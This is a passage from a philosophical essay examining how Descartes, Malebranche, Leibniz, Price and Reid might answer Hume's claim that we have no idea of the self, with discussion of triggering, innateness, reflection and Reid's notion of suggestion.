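Descartes says that the motions of the senses only give the mind an occasion to form its ideas, but it is unclear what giving an occasion involves. He also thinks that bodies cause our sensory ideas, and he relies on this in the Sixth Meditation to prove that bodies exist. Many scholars reconcile the two claims by saying that bodies *trigger* ideas whose content the mind supplies.

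Descartes himself suggests something like this when he discusses the idea of God. He says that a craftsman is the immediate cause of his work, while the person who orders it or promises to pay is only a remote and accidental cause. In the same way, hearing about God may lead us to attend to an idea that our faculty of thinking produces. *Signs Established by Nature*, an abstract for a Quebec seminar on early modern philosophy, extends this to the senses, claiming that external things draw our attention to ideas that are already formed. This doesn't fit well with Descartes's own words, since he says that the mind *forms* the ideas on these occasions and that they exist in us only potentially until then.

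Gorham finds further difficulties. Craftsmen might do the same work without an order, but Descartes thinks that a given motion in the brain is regularly followed by the same sensation, so the motion is hardly an accidental cause. And if the motion is a cue to which the mind responds, the mind must somehow notice the motion first, yet Descartes ridiculed the suggestion that we perceive what is in our brains with another pair of eyes. Ortín Nadal's *Descartes on Natural Signs and the Case of Sensory Perception* (2024) gives a more sympathetic interpretation. Words make us think of things they don't resemble, and Descartes suggests that nature has similarly made motions in the brain into signs, to which the mind is naturally equipped to react. But we had to learn what words mean, whereas nobody learns to feel pain when certain nerves move, so the comparison doesn't explain how the reaction comes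 about.

In *Descartes and the Curious Case of the Origin of Sensory Ideas* (2018), Raffaella De Rosa objects more generally that triggering doesn't solve the problems scholars introduced it to solve, and that it creates new ones. In her view, they have confused the question of what psychological mechanism gives us an idea with the question of what determines its content. She concludes that Descartes's views on innateness, properly understood, explain why bodily states must be causes of sensory ideas.

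De Rosa is writing about ideas such as red and pain, but her distinction matters just as much for the self. Suppose that a child first thinks "I" after being scolded. The scolding may explain why the thought occurred when it did, but not why it was about a subject of experience. Saying that the concept was innate and the scolding triggered it doesn't explain this either, so a rationalist must still say what gives the concept its content.

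### Malebranche: a feeling without an idea

Some of Descartes's followers doubted that we have a clear idea of the self. In *The Search after Truth* (1674–75), Malebranche says that we know bodies through ideas but know our own soul only through consciousness, or inner feeling. He argues that because we have a clear idea of extension, the property of taking up space, we can work out what shapes are possible and how they relate to one another without seeing them. If we had an equally clear idea of the soul, we could work out what feelings it is capable of, but someone who had never felt pain could not deduce that pain exists.

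Malebranche also noticed that when Cartesians argue that colours belong to the mind and not to bodies, they examine the idea of extension, not an idea of the soul. They find that colour can't be a property of extension, and assign it to the soul because it has to belong to something. They don't find it among the soul's possible states.

Malebranche never doubted that the soul exists, and he thought inner feeling was enough to show that it is immaterial. But he gives up the claim that the idea of myself is one of the clearest I have, without relying on anything like the copy principle. His standard, though, demands more than having a concept requires, since a child can have the concept of a dog without being able to deduce what diseases dogs get. So Malebranche gives good reason to doubt that Descartes understood the nature of the mind as well as he understood geometry, but weaker reason to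 doubt that we have any coherent concept of a thinker.

### If a substance can exist by itself, is every perception a substance?

Descartes calls the thinker a *substance*, and Hume attacks that notion in *Of the immateriality of the soul*, the section of the *Treatise* just before *Of personal identity*. He asks philosophers who say that perceptions belong to a substance to produce the impression from which they got the idea, and to say whether it is pleasant, painful or neither, and whether it is always present or comes and goes. He also doubts that any impression could give us the idea, because an impression could represent a substance only by resembling it, and these philosophers don't think that impressions are anything like substances.

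Descartes could ignore these questions, because he doesn't think we copied the idea from an impression. But Hume expects somebody to avoid them by defining a substance as "something which may exist by itself", and his reply doesn't depend on the copy principle. He argues that each perception could exist with nothing to support it, because it is different from everything else in the universe and whatever we clearly conceive may exist in the way we conceive it. A twinge of toothache would then be as much a substance as a soul, so the definition doesn't tell us what a soul is over and above its perceptions.

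Hume shares with his opponents the principle that whatever we can conceive can exist. Regius had also appealed to it, and Descartes acknowledged it as his own but insisted that it holds only for what we conceive clearly and distinctly. He warned that people often think they understand something when they don't.

The best Cartesian answer to Hume builds on this warning. In the *Comments* Descartes defines a *mode* as something we can't clearly understand without also conceiving of the substance it belongs to. Being round is a mode of a ball. I can think about the roundness without attending to the ball, but I can't conceive of roundness without something round. A Cartesian will say that toothache is similar. Hume would need to conceive clearly of hunger that nobody has, but when he imagines a mind containing only hunger, he may just be attending to the hunger and ignoring whoever is hungry.

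Hume can't easily reject this sort of reasoning, because he uses it himself. A few pages earlier, he says that motion is "altogether inconceivable alone", since the idea of motion supposes a body that moves. The Cartesian can ask why the idea of pain doesn't likewise suppose someone who is in pain. Hume might reply that we can see why motion needs a body, because to move is just for a body to change its place, but that we see no similar reason why pain needs someone who has it. The Cartesian will answer that there is a similar reason, because to be in pain is just for someone to hurt.

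Neither side has proved its case. Hume assumes that perceptions aren't modes of a thinker when he says that they are different from everything else in the universe, and the Cartesian assumes the opposite. The question is whether we can really conceive of a pain that nobody has, which Descartes's definitions don't settle. But they do show that Hume hasn't refuted the concept of the minimal self. He has at most shown that "something which may exist by itself" is a bad definition of it.

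The Cartesian answer gives much weaker support for a self that lasts over time, because successive thoughts could be modes of different thinkers. Descartes knew about this gap. In the Second Meditation he says he is certain that he exists for as long as he is thinking, and in the Third he says that the parts of his life don't depend on one another. His having existed a moment ago doesn't imply that he exists now, unless some cause preserves him, and he argues that this cause is God. So even if Descartes is right that I can't conceive of a thought without a thinker, he needs a further argument to reach the one simple, unchanging self that Hume says we have no idea of.

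## Leibniz: we are innate to ourselves

Descartes defended innate ideas by calling them dispositions, which a baby can have without yet thinking of anything. Locke's *Essay* attacks that kind of defence, so Leibniz, who agreed that some ideas are innate, needed a better one. He also gave a new reason to think the idea of the self doesn't come from the senses: each of us already is a self.

### Locke's dilemma

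In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke considers two things people might mean when they say that nature has imprinted a truth on the mind. If they mean that the mind is aware of it, children refute them, because no infant has ever thought that a thing cannot both be and not be. If they mean that a child knows the truth implicitly before hearing it stated, Locke thinks this can only mean that the child is capable of understanding it and agreeing to it. But we are also capable of understanding every theorem in geometry, so all the theorems would be innate too. Locke doubts that mathematicians will believe their diagrams are copies of characters that nature had engraved on their minds.

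Locke is writing about truths here, but he adds that a truth can't be innate unless the ideas in it are, so the dilemma also applies to the idea of the self. Newborn babies presumably don't think "I". If the idea is innate only in the sense that they will one day be able to think it, then the idea of a bicycle is innate too. Hume didn't care when we begin to think, so a rationalist who wants to answer him need only explain how the idea of the self is innate in a sense that the idea of a bicycle is not.

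### The veined block of marble

Leibniz begins his reply by pointing out that we know countless things we aren't thinking about, some of which we can't recall even when we need them. The character who speaks for Locke in the *New Essays* grants this but insists that we must once have been aware of whatever we know. Leibniz replies that if we can have acquired knowledge without being aware of it now, we could also have innate knowledge without ever having been aware of it. We also rely on principles without thinking of them, as when someone argues that Socrates will die because he is human, and leaves out the premise that all humans die. Leibniz says children don't notice what is innate in them because people attend to what they need, and children have more need of what they learn through their senses.

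Leibniz also thinks that at every moment we have infinitely many perceptions that we don't notice because they are too small and numerous or too unvarying. People who live beside a watermill, for example, stop noticing its noise. When we hear the roar of the sea, he argues, we must faintly perceive each wave, since a hundred thousand nothings can't make something. Locke could object that each wave may move the ear slightly without causing any perception, so that the mind hears only the total. Even if this objection succeeds, the example of memory still casts doubt on Locke's claim that nothing can be in the mind unless the mind has at some time been aware of it.

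On the other half of the dilemma, Leibniz accepts much of what Locke considers absurd. He says that all of arithmetic and geometry is innate, though our actual knowledge of them is not. He even says we *learn* innate truths, since learning can consist in drawing them out of ourselves. But he denies that everything we can know is innate. The truth that sweet is not bitter isn't innate in his sense, because those sensations come from the outer senses. He therefore has to explain how an innate idea differs from one we merely have the capacity to acquire.

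He explains it by comparing two blocks of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules from a perfectly uniform block, but could carve anything else from it just as easily. In the other block, veins already mark out the shape of Hercules. The sculptor must still work to uncover and polish them, but Hercules is in a way innate in that block. Leibniz thinks our minds are like the veined block, with natural inclinations towards certain ideas and truths.

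The veins in Leibniz's marble add two things to a bare capacity. They favour one shape over others, whereas wax will take the shape of any seal. They also put the source of the shape inside the block, so that the sculptor uncovers it rather than imposing it. Only the second helps against Locke, because an inclination towards something doesn't show that the idea of it is innate. Most people come to like sugar more easily than olives, but nobody concludes that they were born with an idea of sugar. Like Descartes's comparison with gout, the marble comparison clarifies the view but gives us no reason to believe it.

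Leibniz also complains that a bare capacity explains nothing. In *New Essays*, he calls the blank tablet a fiction and says that philosophers who take away all the ideas can't say what remains. In the Preface, he mocks earlier thinkers who invented a "faculty" for whatever they wanted to explain, as if a watch told the time by a time-telling faculty and needed no wheels. Leibniz reasonably asks how the capacity works, but Locke could answer without accepting innate ideas, since the wheels of a watch explain how it tells the time without containing any idea of time.

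Leibniz has a real argument in the case of mathematics, which he sets out in a 1702 letter to Sophie Charlotte, Queen of Prussia. Strickland (2011) translates the letter and an earlier draft in *Leibniz and the Two Sophies*. Leibniz says that adding up the odd numbers in order gives the square numbers: 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. Someone could check this a hundred thousand times and still not be certain that it always holds, unless they learned the proof. The senses show us only particular cases, so Leibniz concludes that we must draw such truths partly from ourselves.

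This argument doesn't extend to the self, because "I exist" is not a theorem and might have been false. So even if Leibniz is right about arithmetic, he needs a different reason for thinking the idea of the self is innate.

### From "I" to substance

In the Preface to the *New Essays*, Leibniz replies to Locke's claim that all our ideas come from sensation or reflection. He says that to reflect is to attend to what is within us, and that the senses can't have given us what we already carry with us. Each of us is a being, a unity and a substance that lasts through time, changes and acts, so we can find the ideas of being, unity, substance, duration, change and action by attending to ourselves. Leibniz holds that these ideas are innate in us because "we are innate to ourselves, so to speak". He adds that these facts about us are always present to the understanding, though our needs and distractions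 often stop us from being aware of them. When Locke's spokesman suggests that all our ideas may come from outside us, Leibniz answers that we would then have to be outside ourselves.

In the first chapter of Book II, Leibniz calls the soul its own immediate internal object. He thinks things in the world are only indirect objects of thought, because they can't act on the soul directly. He also makes the intellect itself an exception to the old maxim that there is nothing in the intellect that was not first in the senses.

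In the letter to Sophie Charlotte, Leibniz explains how much he thinks follows from this exception. He had read a letter from Paris that discussed whether anything in our thoughts doesn't come from the senses, and he answers by sorting our notions into three kinds. Some belong to a single sense. We recognise blue when we see it, but we can't define it for someone who has never seen it, and can only show it to them. Others, such as notions of number and shape, come through more than one sense, and we can define them. The third kind is beyond the senses and the imagination, and Leibniz's example is what I think of when I think of myself. He says that thinking of a colour is different from considering that I am thinking of it. The second thought includes the "I", which differs from the colour as much as the two thoughts differ from each other.

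Leibniz then argues that when I conceive that other beings could also say "I", or that someone could say it on their behalf, I conceive of substance in general. Thinking about myself also gives me the notions of cause, effect, action and similarity. So Leibniz forms the idea of substance by generalising from the one substance he thinks he knows from the inside, rather than by looking at wax or gold and asking what lies beneath its qualities.

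According to the *New Essays*, Locke held that neither sensation nor reflection gives us an idea of substance. When the Bishop of Worcester pressed him on the soul, Locke replied that we experience ourselves thinking and that thinking, since it can't exist by itself, must have something to support it. He infers a support that he never finds, which makes him an easy target for Hume's demand to produce the impression of a substance. Leibniz would escape that demand if he were right that each of us is directly acquainted with a substance.

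### What Leibniz could say to Hume, and Hume's answer

Hume asks which impression the idea of the self copies. Leibniz could reply that this question makes sense only for ideas of things other than ourselves. A scarlet coat is outside me, so to think of it I need something in my mind to stand in for it. I don't need a stand-in to think of myself, because I am already present to my own mind.

Leibniz could also explain why Hume found no impression of the self when he looked for one. Hume said that such an impression would have to stay the same for a person's whole life, but unvarying perceptions are among those that Leibniz says we fail to notice. If the self were present to us without variation, we would overlook it as a miller overlooks the noise of his mill, so an impression would be harder for Hume to find the more closely it met his requirement.

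This reply weakens Hume's evidence but doesn't provide any evidence for a self. Someone could use the same explanation for why we never notice a guardian angel. We can test the explanation for the mill, because the miller notices the silence when the wheel stops, but we can't test it this way for the self, because nobody can switch off the self and notice what is missing.

Hume has two answers to the argument from reflection itself. The first is that being a unity doesn't show that one has the idea of unity. A pebble is one thing, and it lasts and changes, but it has no ideas of unity, duration or change. Leibniz can hardly deny this, because he thinks that animals also have simple, imperishable souls, yet he doesn't credit them with the ideas that human beings get by reflection. Reflection must therefore account for the difference between animals and human beings. The second answer is that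 reflecting on something that is in fact one thing isn't enough to give us the idea of its unity. For centuries people saw Venus in the evening and in the morning without realising that they were seeing one planet. Reflection has to present the self *as* one thing, and Hume reports that he doesn't find this when he looks inward.

Hume's second answer is that we aren't unities. If the bundle view is right, people who attend to themselves are attending to a system of perceptions. By Leibniz's reasoning, they should then get the idea of such a system, which is the idea Hume says we have. Leibniz argues from what we are to what ideas we have, so he can't persuade someone who disagrees about what we are. He also can't use the idea of a simple self to prove that we are simple selves, because his explanation of the idea assumes that we are.

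Leibniz does have a separate argument for simplicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* quotes. He asks us to imagine a thinking, perceiving machine enlarged until we could walk around inside it as if it were a windmill. We would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. He concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, not composite things. This argument may have force against people who think that matter can perceive, but it does little against Hume. For Hume, the parts of the mind are themselves perceptions, so he doesn't have to explain how mechanical parts could produce one. He admits that he can't explain what ties the perceptions together, but the windmill argument doesn't address that problem.

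*Leibniz on Self-Awareness as a Source of Metaphysical Insight* (1981), a doctoral dissertation, finds a more promising argument in Leibniz, based on the claim that we could not be aware of ourselves unless we were substances. If Leibniz could prove this, he could use self-awareness, which Hume might grant, to argue that the self is a substance, which Hume denies. But Hume could reply that self-awareness is only a matter of some perceptions in a bundle being about others, as when a memory of yesterday's anger makes someone ashamed. Leibniz would then have to show that this account leaves something out.

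Like Descartes's argument, the argument from reflection supports a minimal self better than a lasting one. Leibniz says that we find the idea of duration in ourselves, "because we last through time", but his account of what makes a person the same over time relies on perceptions that the person doesn't notice. He says that traces of our earlier states survive in our present perceptions and make each of us the same individual even after we have forgotten those states, though only a superior mind could read the traces. On this view, the man who has forgotten what he did on 11 March 1719 still carries traces of that day. Hume could accept something similar, since he too thinks that causes connect us with forgotten times. Neither of them learned about those connections just by looking inward, so Leibniz can't say that reflection shows me that I am the one who lived through that day.

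### Is reflection a kind of experience?

Even if Leibniz is right that we find being, unity and substance in ourselves, he faces the same difficulty as Descartes. Locke counts reflection as experience, so these concepts would be derived from experience rather than triggered by it. Locke defines reflection as "that notice which the mind takes of its own operations" (quoted in *The Concept of Reflexion in Immanuel Kant's Critique of the Pure Reason*, 2024). Leibniz even invites the objection by saying that Locke's view is probably no different from his own at bottom, since Locke recognises reflection as a source of ideas. The Leibniz scholar Nicholas Jolley wrote in 1998 that most readers have considered Leibniz's use of reflection to defend innateness "an embarrassment, and with good reason". Robiolio (2025) quotes this verdict to oppose it in *Completing Leibniz's Phenomenology of Reflexivity*.

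Some of the trouble comes from the word "innate". Roinila explains in *Common Notions and Instincts as Sources of Moral Knowledge* that Leibniz uses it for concepts and principles that do not originate in the senses. If "the senses" means sight, hearing and so on, the idea of the self is innate, but so is every other idea we get by looking inward. Leibniz's list in the Preface includes pleasure, an idea we have "because we have pleasure". Hume would agree with that explanation and say that the idea copies an impression. In Book I, Leibniz also says that we can only sense what joy and sorrow are, and he calls this inner experience, a confused kind of knowledge. So he recognises an inner experience that differs from reasoning, and at least one idea on his list seems to come from it. He needs to show that we get the ideas of unity and substance in some other way.

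Readers disagree about whether he can. Pomona College's course page *Leibniz on Innate Ideas* (2025) takes him to mean that we perceive objects in the mind much as we perceive external ones. This reading fits his habit of explaining an idea by pointing to what we are. But if it is right, Locke could accept the whole account and call it empiricism.

The drafts of the letter to Sophie Charlotte are compatible with this reading, even though Leibniz deleted a phrase that supports it. In the earliest draft, *Sur ce qui passe les sens et la matiere*, he wrote that we find the conception of being and truth in this "I", or in the internal sense. Strickland records that in the next draft Leibniz crossed out the words about the internal sense, leaving "in this self, and in the understanding". But a few paragraphs earlier in the same draft, he had begun to use "internal sense" for the faculty that brings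 together what we see, hear and touch. The final letter calls this faculty the imagination, and Leibniz thinks that the "I" is beyond the imagination. He therefore had a good reason to drop the phrase even if he still thought of reflection as inner experience.

Another dissertation, *Locke and Leibniz* (1991), argues that Leibniz has a coherent theory of innateness, in which we know innate truths by reflecting on the enduring properties of the soul. It traces his differences with Locke to the different questions they ask. Locke wants to explain how people come to grasp a truth, whereas Leibniz wants to know what in reality underlies it. This reading makes Leibniz more consistent but less useful against Hume. If Leibniz is not explaining how we come to have the concept of a self, he is not offering a rival to the copy principle.

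*Reflection and Rationality in Leibniz* offers the rationalist a more helpful interpretation. On this account, a substance that reflects must recognise itself as a single substance that has perceptions. This recognition has the same structure as a judgment, in which we say something of a subject, and so it explains why Leibniz thinks only beings who reflect can reason. Robiolio goes further and argues that a mind with no notion of itself would also have no notion of anything else. An animal's sensations would seem to it neither internal nor external, and so would not seem to be about a world. Robiolio acknowledges that much of this is only implicit in what Leibniz wrote.

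If these interpretations are right, we don't get the notion of the self by observing the self as one more thing, because we already need the notion to judge that something is the case or to take a sensation to be about a tree. An empiricist can reply that these acts may require only the ability to distinguish oneself from other things, not a concept of a self. A cat that stalks a bird treats the bird as separate from itself, and it may do so without any such concept. The interpretations also leave open where a mind gets the content of the thought that it is a single substance.

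The 1981 dissertation takes a position between these readings. It says that we can't be aware of ourselves without thinking of ourselves in certain ways, and that we reach concepts such as substance by spelling out what is implicit in that awareness. But it also attributes to Leibniz the view that a concept is valid only if we can find something in experience to which it applies, and that for these concepts we find it mainly in reflection. Reflection would then both reveal the concept of the self and confirm it. Hume's report of what he found by looking inward would count against the concept, since he says it fails a test close to Leibniz's.

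Leibniz's own comparison with marble shows what his argument about the self lacks. The veins that mark out Hercules in the block correspond to an idea that we are inclined to form but have not yet formed. But his claim that we are innate to ourselves establishes only that the thinker is there beforehand, not that the thinker is inclined to form an idea of itself. Similarly, a block can be marble all the way through without having veins that trace the block's own shape. For the concept of the self to be innate in the way that Hercules is, we would have to be naturally disposed to think of ourselves as single substances, in addition to being single substances.

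Leibniz comes closest to describing such a disposition when he says that the ideas of being, possibility and sameness are essential to our minds and enter into all our thoughts. But he does not give a similar account of the "I". He says that the knowledge of being is included in our knowledge of ourselves, so he takes self-knowledge for granted and uses it to explain the other concepts. His explanations of those concepts mostly have the form "we have the idea because we are the thing". On the most natural reading, then, he rejects the claim that experience fails to supply the concept of a self, but he does not reject, at least for this concept, the claim that every coherent concept is derived from experience, provided that experience includes reflection. This puts him nearer to the philosophers who say that we are aware of a self than to those who say that experience only triggers the thought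 of one.

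## Price and Reid: replies written to Hume himself

Leibniz traces the idea of the self to reflection, so Locke and Hume can answer that he traces it to experience. Richard Price and Thomas Reid wrote after reading Hume, and both attack the copy principle directly. Price argues that the understanding gives us simple ideas that the senses could not supply. Reid argues that human nature makes us think of a mind when we have a sensation, although no sensation resembles a mind.

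### Price: the understanding as a source of ideas

Price was a Nonconformist minister and an acquaintance of Hume's. He wrote *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758) mainly to show that we perceive right and wrong with the understanding. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had argued that we perceive them with a "moral sense", which makes some actions please us and others displease us. Price thought Hutcheson had assumed that only a sense can give us a simple idea, and tried to refute that assumption before turning to morality.

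Price points out that the eye can't judge harmony and the ear can't judge colours. Yet we can compare a sound with a colour, and notice that there are two of them and that they differ. He infers that whatever makes the comparison is not a sense, and that our ideas of number, identity and difference come from it. When a woman sees a red door and hears a bell, she gets the red and the ringing from her senses, but on Price's view she needs her understanding to think of them as two things.

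An empiricist could reply that she needs only the ability to tell colours from sounds, not an extra idea. Price's example from geometry is harder to answer that way. When one straight line meets another, the two angles it makes add up to two right angles. Someone can look at the angles for a long time without thinking of this. Once they see that it must be true, they are thinking of an equality, which is neither an angle nor part of one. Price concludes that the idea of equality came with this immediate insight, which he calls *intuition*. Reasoning, he thinks, is different and can't give us new simple ideas, because nobody can investigate something they have no idea of.

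Price gives the same account of several other ideas, including substance, duration and cause. He says the senses show us only the qualities of things, but we can't help seeing that motion implies something that moves. Locke had derived the idea of duration from noticing that our thoughts follow one another. Price answers that we must already have the idea of duration to think of one thing following another, so watching our thoughts only helps us estimate how much time has passed. On causes, he agrees with Malebranche and Hume, whom he mentions in a note, that we observe only one event following another. But he thinks we see by intuition that every new event must have a cause, so our idea of a cause contains more than we observe.

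After discussing causes, Price complains that some people, unable to find where such ideas come from, have concluded that we don't have them. He thinks this would be unreasonable even if the origin were very hard to discover. An explorer who can't find the source of a river shouldn't deny that there is a river. Later he names Hume and makes three charges against the thesis that all our ideas are impressions or copies of impressions: it has no proof, it assumes the point in question, and it ends by destroying all truth.

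Price's complaint that Hume gave no proof is unfair, because Hume had offered evidence from the regular pairing of ideas with impressions and from people who lack one of the senses. But Price was right to worry that Hume assumes what he needs to prove, and Flew and Bennett later made much the same charge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price* (2019), Price's main argument against empiricism relies on what J. L. Mackie later called "companions in guilt". An empiricist may be happy to give up the idea of objective moral rightness because no experience supplies it. But if number, identity and cause are in the same position, the empiricist must either derive them from experience after all or deny that we clearly understand them. Hume does some of each, deriving a reduced idea of cause from experience and denying that we have any idea of substance beyond a collection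 of qualities. So Price's argument makes the copy principle harder to accept, though it doesn't show that Hume contradicts himself.

### Does Price's argument reach the self?

Price does not include the self among the ideas he traces to the understanding in this discussion. When he classifies our ideas, he says the mind learns about will, consciousness and memory by contemplating itself, which sounds like Locke's reflection. He also says inner consciousness gives us the idea of the particular kind of power we have as agents, though the general idea of power comes from the understanding.

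Price comes closest to Hume's topic in a note about matter that he added to the third edition. Any piece of matter has parts that could exist in different places, so it seems to be many things and not one. Price thinks that dividing anything truly single would destroy it. He says this is true of the being that each person calls himself, and that no one can conceive of half of himself. Hume would have disagreed, since he thought he could conceive of a mind reduced to a single perception. In the note, Price discusses what the self is like but doesn't explain how we get the idea of it.

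A reader who wants a Pricean argument about the concept of the self must therefore supply it. It might run as follows:

1. Pains and thoughts are modes, that is, ways for something to be.
2. The understanding sees that a mode implies something that has it.
3. So when we see this about our own pains and thoughts, we get the idea of something that has them.

Price states the second premise himself, though his examples are motion and extension. The Cartesian answer to Hume used a similar premise. Price adds that the idea of the owner comes to us as we see that there must be one.

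Price's account has a difficulty that he noticed in other people's theories. Some philosophers said that we form the general idea of a triangle by starting from a particular triangle and leaving out what is peculiar to it. Price objects that we wouldn't know what to leave out unless we already had the general idea. One could likewise object that we can't see that a pain must have an owner unless we already have the idea of an owner. Price could reply that the idea and the insight arrive together, but then the insight wouldn't explain the idea. Like Descartes's argument, Price's supports only a minimal self.

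Price is cautious about calling any of these ideas innate. He reports the view of Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century English philosopher who influenced him, that the mind contains general notions as a seed contains a tree. Price won't condemn this view, but says he wouldn't like to have to defend it. He also quotes his contemporary James Harris, who allowed that the objects we sense may awaken the powers of the understanding, but denied that the senses contain those powers, any more than a spark contains the explosion of the cannon it sets off. Harris's spark is a good example of a trigger, and Reid applied the same idea to the self.

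### Reid: a smell suggests a mind

Derek Brookes describes Reid's slow progress towards a reply to Hume in the introduction to a 1997 critical edition of Reid's *Inquiry*. As a young man Reid accepted the system of George Berkeley, the Irish philosopher who denied that matter exists and held that there are only minds and their ideas. Then he read Hume's *Treatise* and concluded that the same principles ruled out minds too. For almost twenty years he answered only that this was contrary to common sense. A manuscript of 1748 defends the common-sense view of the self against Hume, apparently without yet rejecting the theory that had led to Hume's conclusion. In July 1758, the year of Price's book, Reid read a paper to a philosophical society in Aberdeen on whether every idea must be a copy of an earlier impression, and by the following April he was sure that the answer was no.

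*An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) begins with smell, because Reid thinks it is the simplest of the senses. He imagines someone who has never been able to smell and suddenly smells a rose. This person finds nothing in the smell that resembles a rose. The smell has no shape or place, and it exists only while he smells it. But Reid says that nobody can conceive of a smell existing without anything that smells it. He jokes that if there can be thought without a thinker, there can be treason without a traitor. He admits that he can't prove his claim, and says that trying to prove it seems to him almost as absurd as denying it.

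The joke doesn't refute Hume. Treason needs a traitor because the word means a crime that somebody commits, and Hume would deny that a smell or a pain is something that somebody does. But Reid found a weakness in Hume's argument for unowned perceptions, which was that we can conceive of a perception by itself and that whatever we clearly conceive can exist. Reid disputed the principle that we can't conceive of impossible things in his *Essays* of 1785, as Price reports in a late note. He pointed out that we understand statements of impossibilities, and that mathematicians often ask us to suppose something impossible in a proof. If Reid is right, conceiving of a hunger that nobody feels doesn't show that there could be one. Price accepted the principle and replied that supposing something is different from conceiving it. He would have to say that nobody really conceives of a hunger without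 an owner.

Reid then asks how people get the notion of a thing that has their sensations. Nobody can remember acquiring it, and he says that all languages have it built into them. He argues that we can't have copied it from a sensation, because a sensation comes and goes while the mind continues. We can't have got it by reflection either, because the mind isn't like anything we are conscious of. So far this agrees with Hume, who reports finding only perceptions when he looks inward. But Reid is certain that we have the notion, so he concludes that our constitution supplies it when we have a sensation, or, in his term, that the sensation *suggests* the mind.

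He introduces the word with an example. When we hear a certain noise in the street, we immediately think of a passing coach and believe that one is there, though the noise is nothing like a coach. We had to learn this connection. Reid thinks that other connections work in the same way but are natural, so nobody has to learn them. In the case of the self, the process has these steps:

1. A sensation occurs, such as the smell of a rose.
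2. The person immediately conceives of a mind, even if they have never had a notion of one before.
3. Along with the conception comes the belief that this mind exists and that the smell is one of its sensations.

The person doesn't reach the notion by comparing the smell with a mind, because they have no notion of a mind until the smell occurs. Reid uses this against the common view that we get the idea of a relation only by comparing the things related. He says that in this case the smell suggests both the mind and the relation between them.

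Reid thinks a sensation of smell gives us our first notion of a mind. He distinguishes this from learning by experience that freezing follows cold, and from an infant's fear of an angry face. The infant is frightened without having learned what the face means, but Reid doesn't say that the face gives the infant its first notion of anger. He compares the way smell gives us the notion of a mind to magic, and says the same of touch. When we press a table, we feel something that is nothing like hardness, yet we immediately conceive of something whose parts hold firmly together.

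Reid gives a triggering account of the concept of a self. A sensation regularly brings on the concept because of how human beings are made. The concept doesn't resemble the sensation, and we don't infer it from the sensation or learn to connect the two. Unlike Descartes, Reid doesn't have to explain how the mind could respond to motions in the brain, because his trigger is a sensation, which is already in the mind.

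The trigger need not work from birth. Reid points out that a blow makes an infant cry but makes an older child resentful and ready to resist. He thinks this change is natural, and that the power to reflect on our own thoughts and existence may also develop gradually. A newborn may feel things without thinking about itself. *Nativism and the Nature of Thought in Reid's Account of Our Knowledge* (2006) denies that Reid wanted to claim that we are born with thoughts. Locke's argument that infants don't think the supposedly innate truths is therefore no objection to Reid's view.

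### What suggestion explains

Reid admits that we don't know how a sensation suggests a mind. *The Function of Sensations in Reid* finds that neither Reid nor his commentators have explained well how sensations act as signs even when we perceive external things, a subject on which Reid says much more. A critic might think that "suggestion" only names what needs explaining.

Brookes shows that Reid took his answer from Isaac Newton's rules for doing science. If two things always go together and no known law explains why, we should treat their connection as a law of nature until we find a more general law that explains it. Newton could describe how bodies attract one another without knowing why they do. Similarly, Reid can say that sensations bring the thought of a mind with them and leave the cause to later inquiry.

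The answer is reasonable, but it is open to De Rosa's objection to triggering, because Reid's law specifies when the thought occurs but doesn't explain what makes it a thought about a mind.

In the *Essays*, Reid says that we know what hardness is in itself but have "only a relative and obscure notion" of qualities such as heat and smell in bodies (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*). We think of the heat in a fire merely as whatever produces a certain feeling in us. His account of the mind in the *Inquiry* sounds more like his account of heat than of hardness. He describes the mind as the thing that has all the sensations, thoughts and purposes we are conscious of, and that is related to all of them in the same way without being any of them. This distinguishes the self from its thoughts but doesn't tell us much about what sort of thing it is.

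Reid does add that our sensations suggest a mind that lasts, staying the same while they change. A triggering account allows this, since a triggered concept may contain more than its trigger does. But Reid's argument that a smell needs something that smells it gives us reason to believe only in a minimal self. He was aware of this gap, because he asks how Descartes could know that the "I" of this moment is the "I" of yesterday. Memory may help, since Reid holds that when I remember yesterday's smell, I believe that there was such a smell without inferring it from anything in my mind now. But to know that I lasted from yesterday until today, I must also be right that I was the one who smelled it.

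### The blind man and the pin

To decide whether the theory of ideas was true, Reid tested it on the notion of extension, or taking up space. He thought blind people had this notion, since the blind mathematician Nicholas Saunderson understood cones and spheres as well as Newton did. So he set sight aside and asked whether anyone could get the notion from feelings of touch.

Reid imagines a blind man who has lost, through illness, everything he learned by touch. The man has no notion of the shape or size of anything, including his own body, but he can still reason. When somebody pricks him with a pin, he feels a sharp pain, but he can't infer from it that pins exist or that anything has a shape, any more than he could from an attack of gout.

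Reid then gives the man more varied experiences. Somebody presses a blunt object against him until it bruises him, touches a larger or smaller area of his skin, and draws something across his hand or face. The man tries to move a limb that is held still, and finally he succeeds in moving one. Each time he has a new feeling, but Reid can't see how any of these feelings could give the man the notion of space. Reid adds that an unborn child also moves, and probably feels it, without having any idea of motion.

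Reid therefore says he will concede to the sceptics if they can show that even one of our notions of the qualities of matter comes from sensation or resembles a sensation. If they can't, then, as he wrote of Hume in a manuscript that Brookes quotes, "his System falls to pieces". Brookes suggests that Hume may have prompted Reid to simplify his case in this way. Hume had seen a draft of the book and wrote about it to the Edinburgh minister Hugh Blair in July 1762, in a letter that Wood (1986) published in *David Hume on Thomas Reid's An Inquiry into the Human Mind*. In his comments on the draft, Hume repeated his evidence for the copy principle and said that it must stand if nobody could find an exception, so one good exception would be enough to refute it.

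Extension would be a much more damaging exception than the missing shade of blue. Hume could dismiss the shade as a rare curiosity, but everyone has the notion of extension, and geometers reason about it more exactly than about almost anything else. If the idea of extension copies no impression, then a clear idea can fail Hume's test, and finding no impression of a self no longer shows that we have no idea of one. Hume would still have his other grounds for suspicion. Reid's test can only remove an objection to the claim that we have an idea of the self, and can't show that the claim is true.

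The test probably does not succeed. An empiricist can say that we get the notion of extension from the way several sensations are arranged, not from any one of them. If two pins prick me, one on the hand and one on the shoulder, I seem to feel the pains in different places. Reid would answer that I can do so only because I already have a notion of my body and the distances between its parts. He may be right, but he supports this by considering what a man in an impossible situation could think, just as Hume considered a mind that contained only hunger. Reid also staked more on the test than he needed to, because even if we get the notion of extension from touch, we may not get the notion of a self from any sensation.

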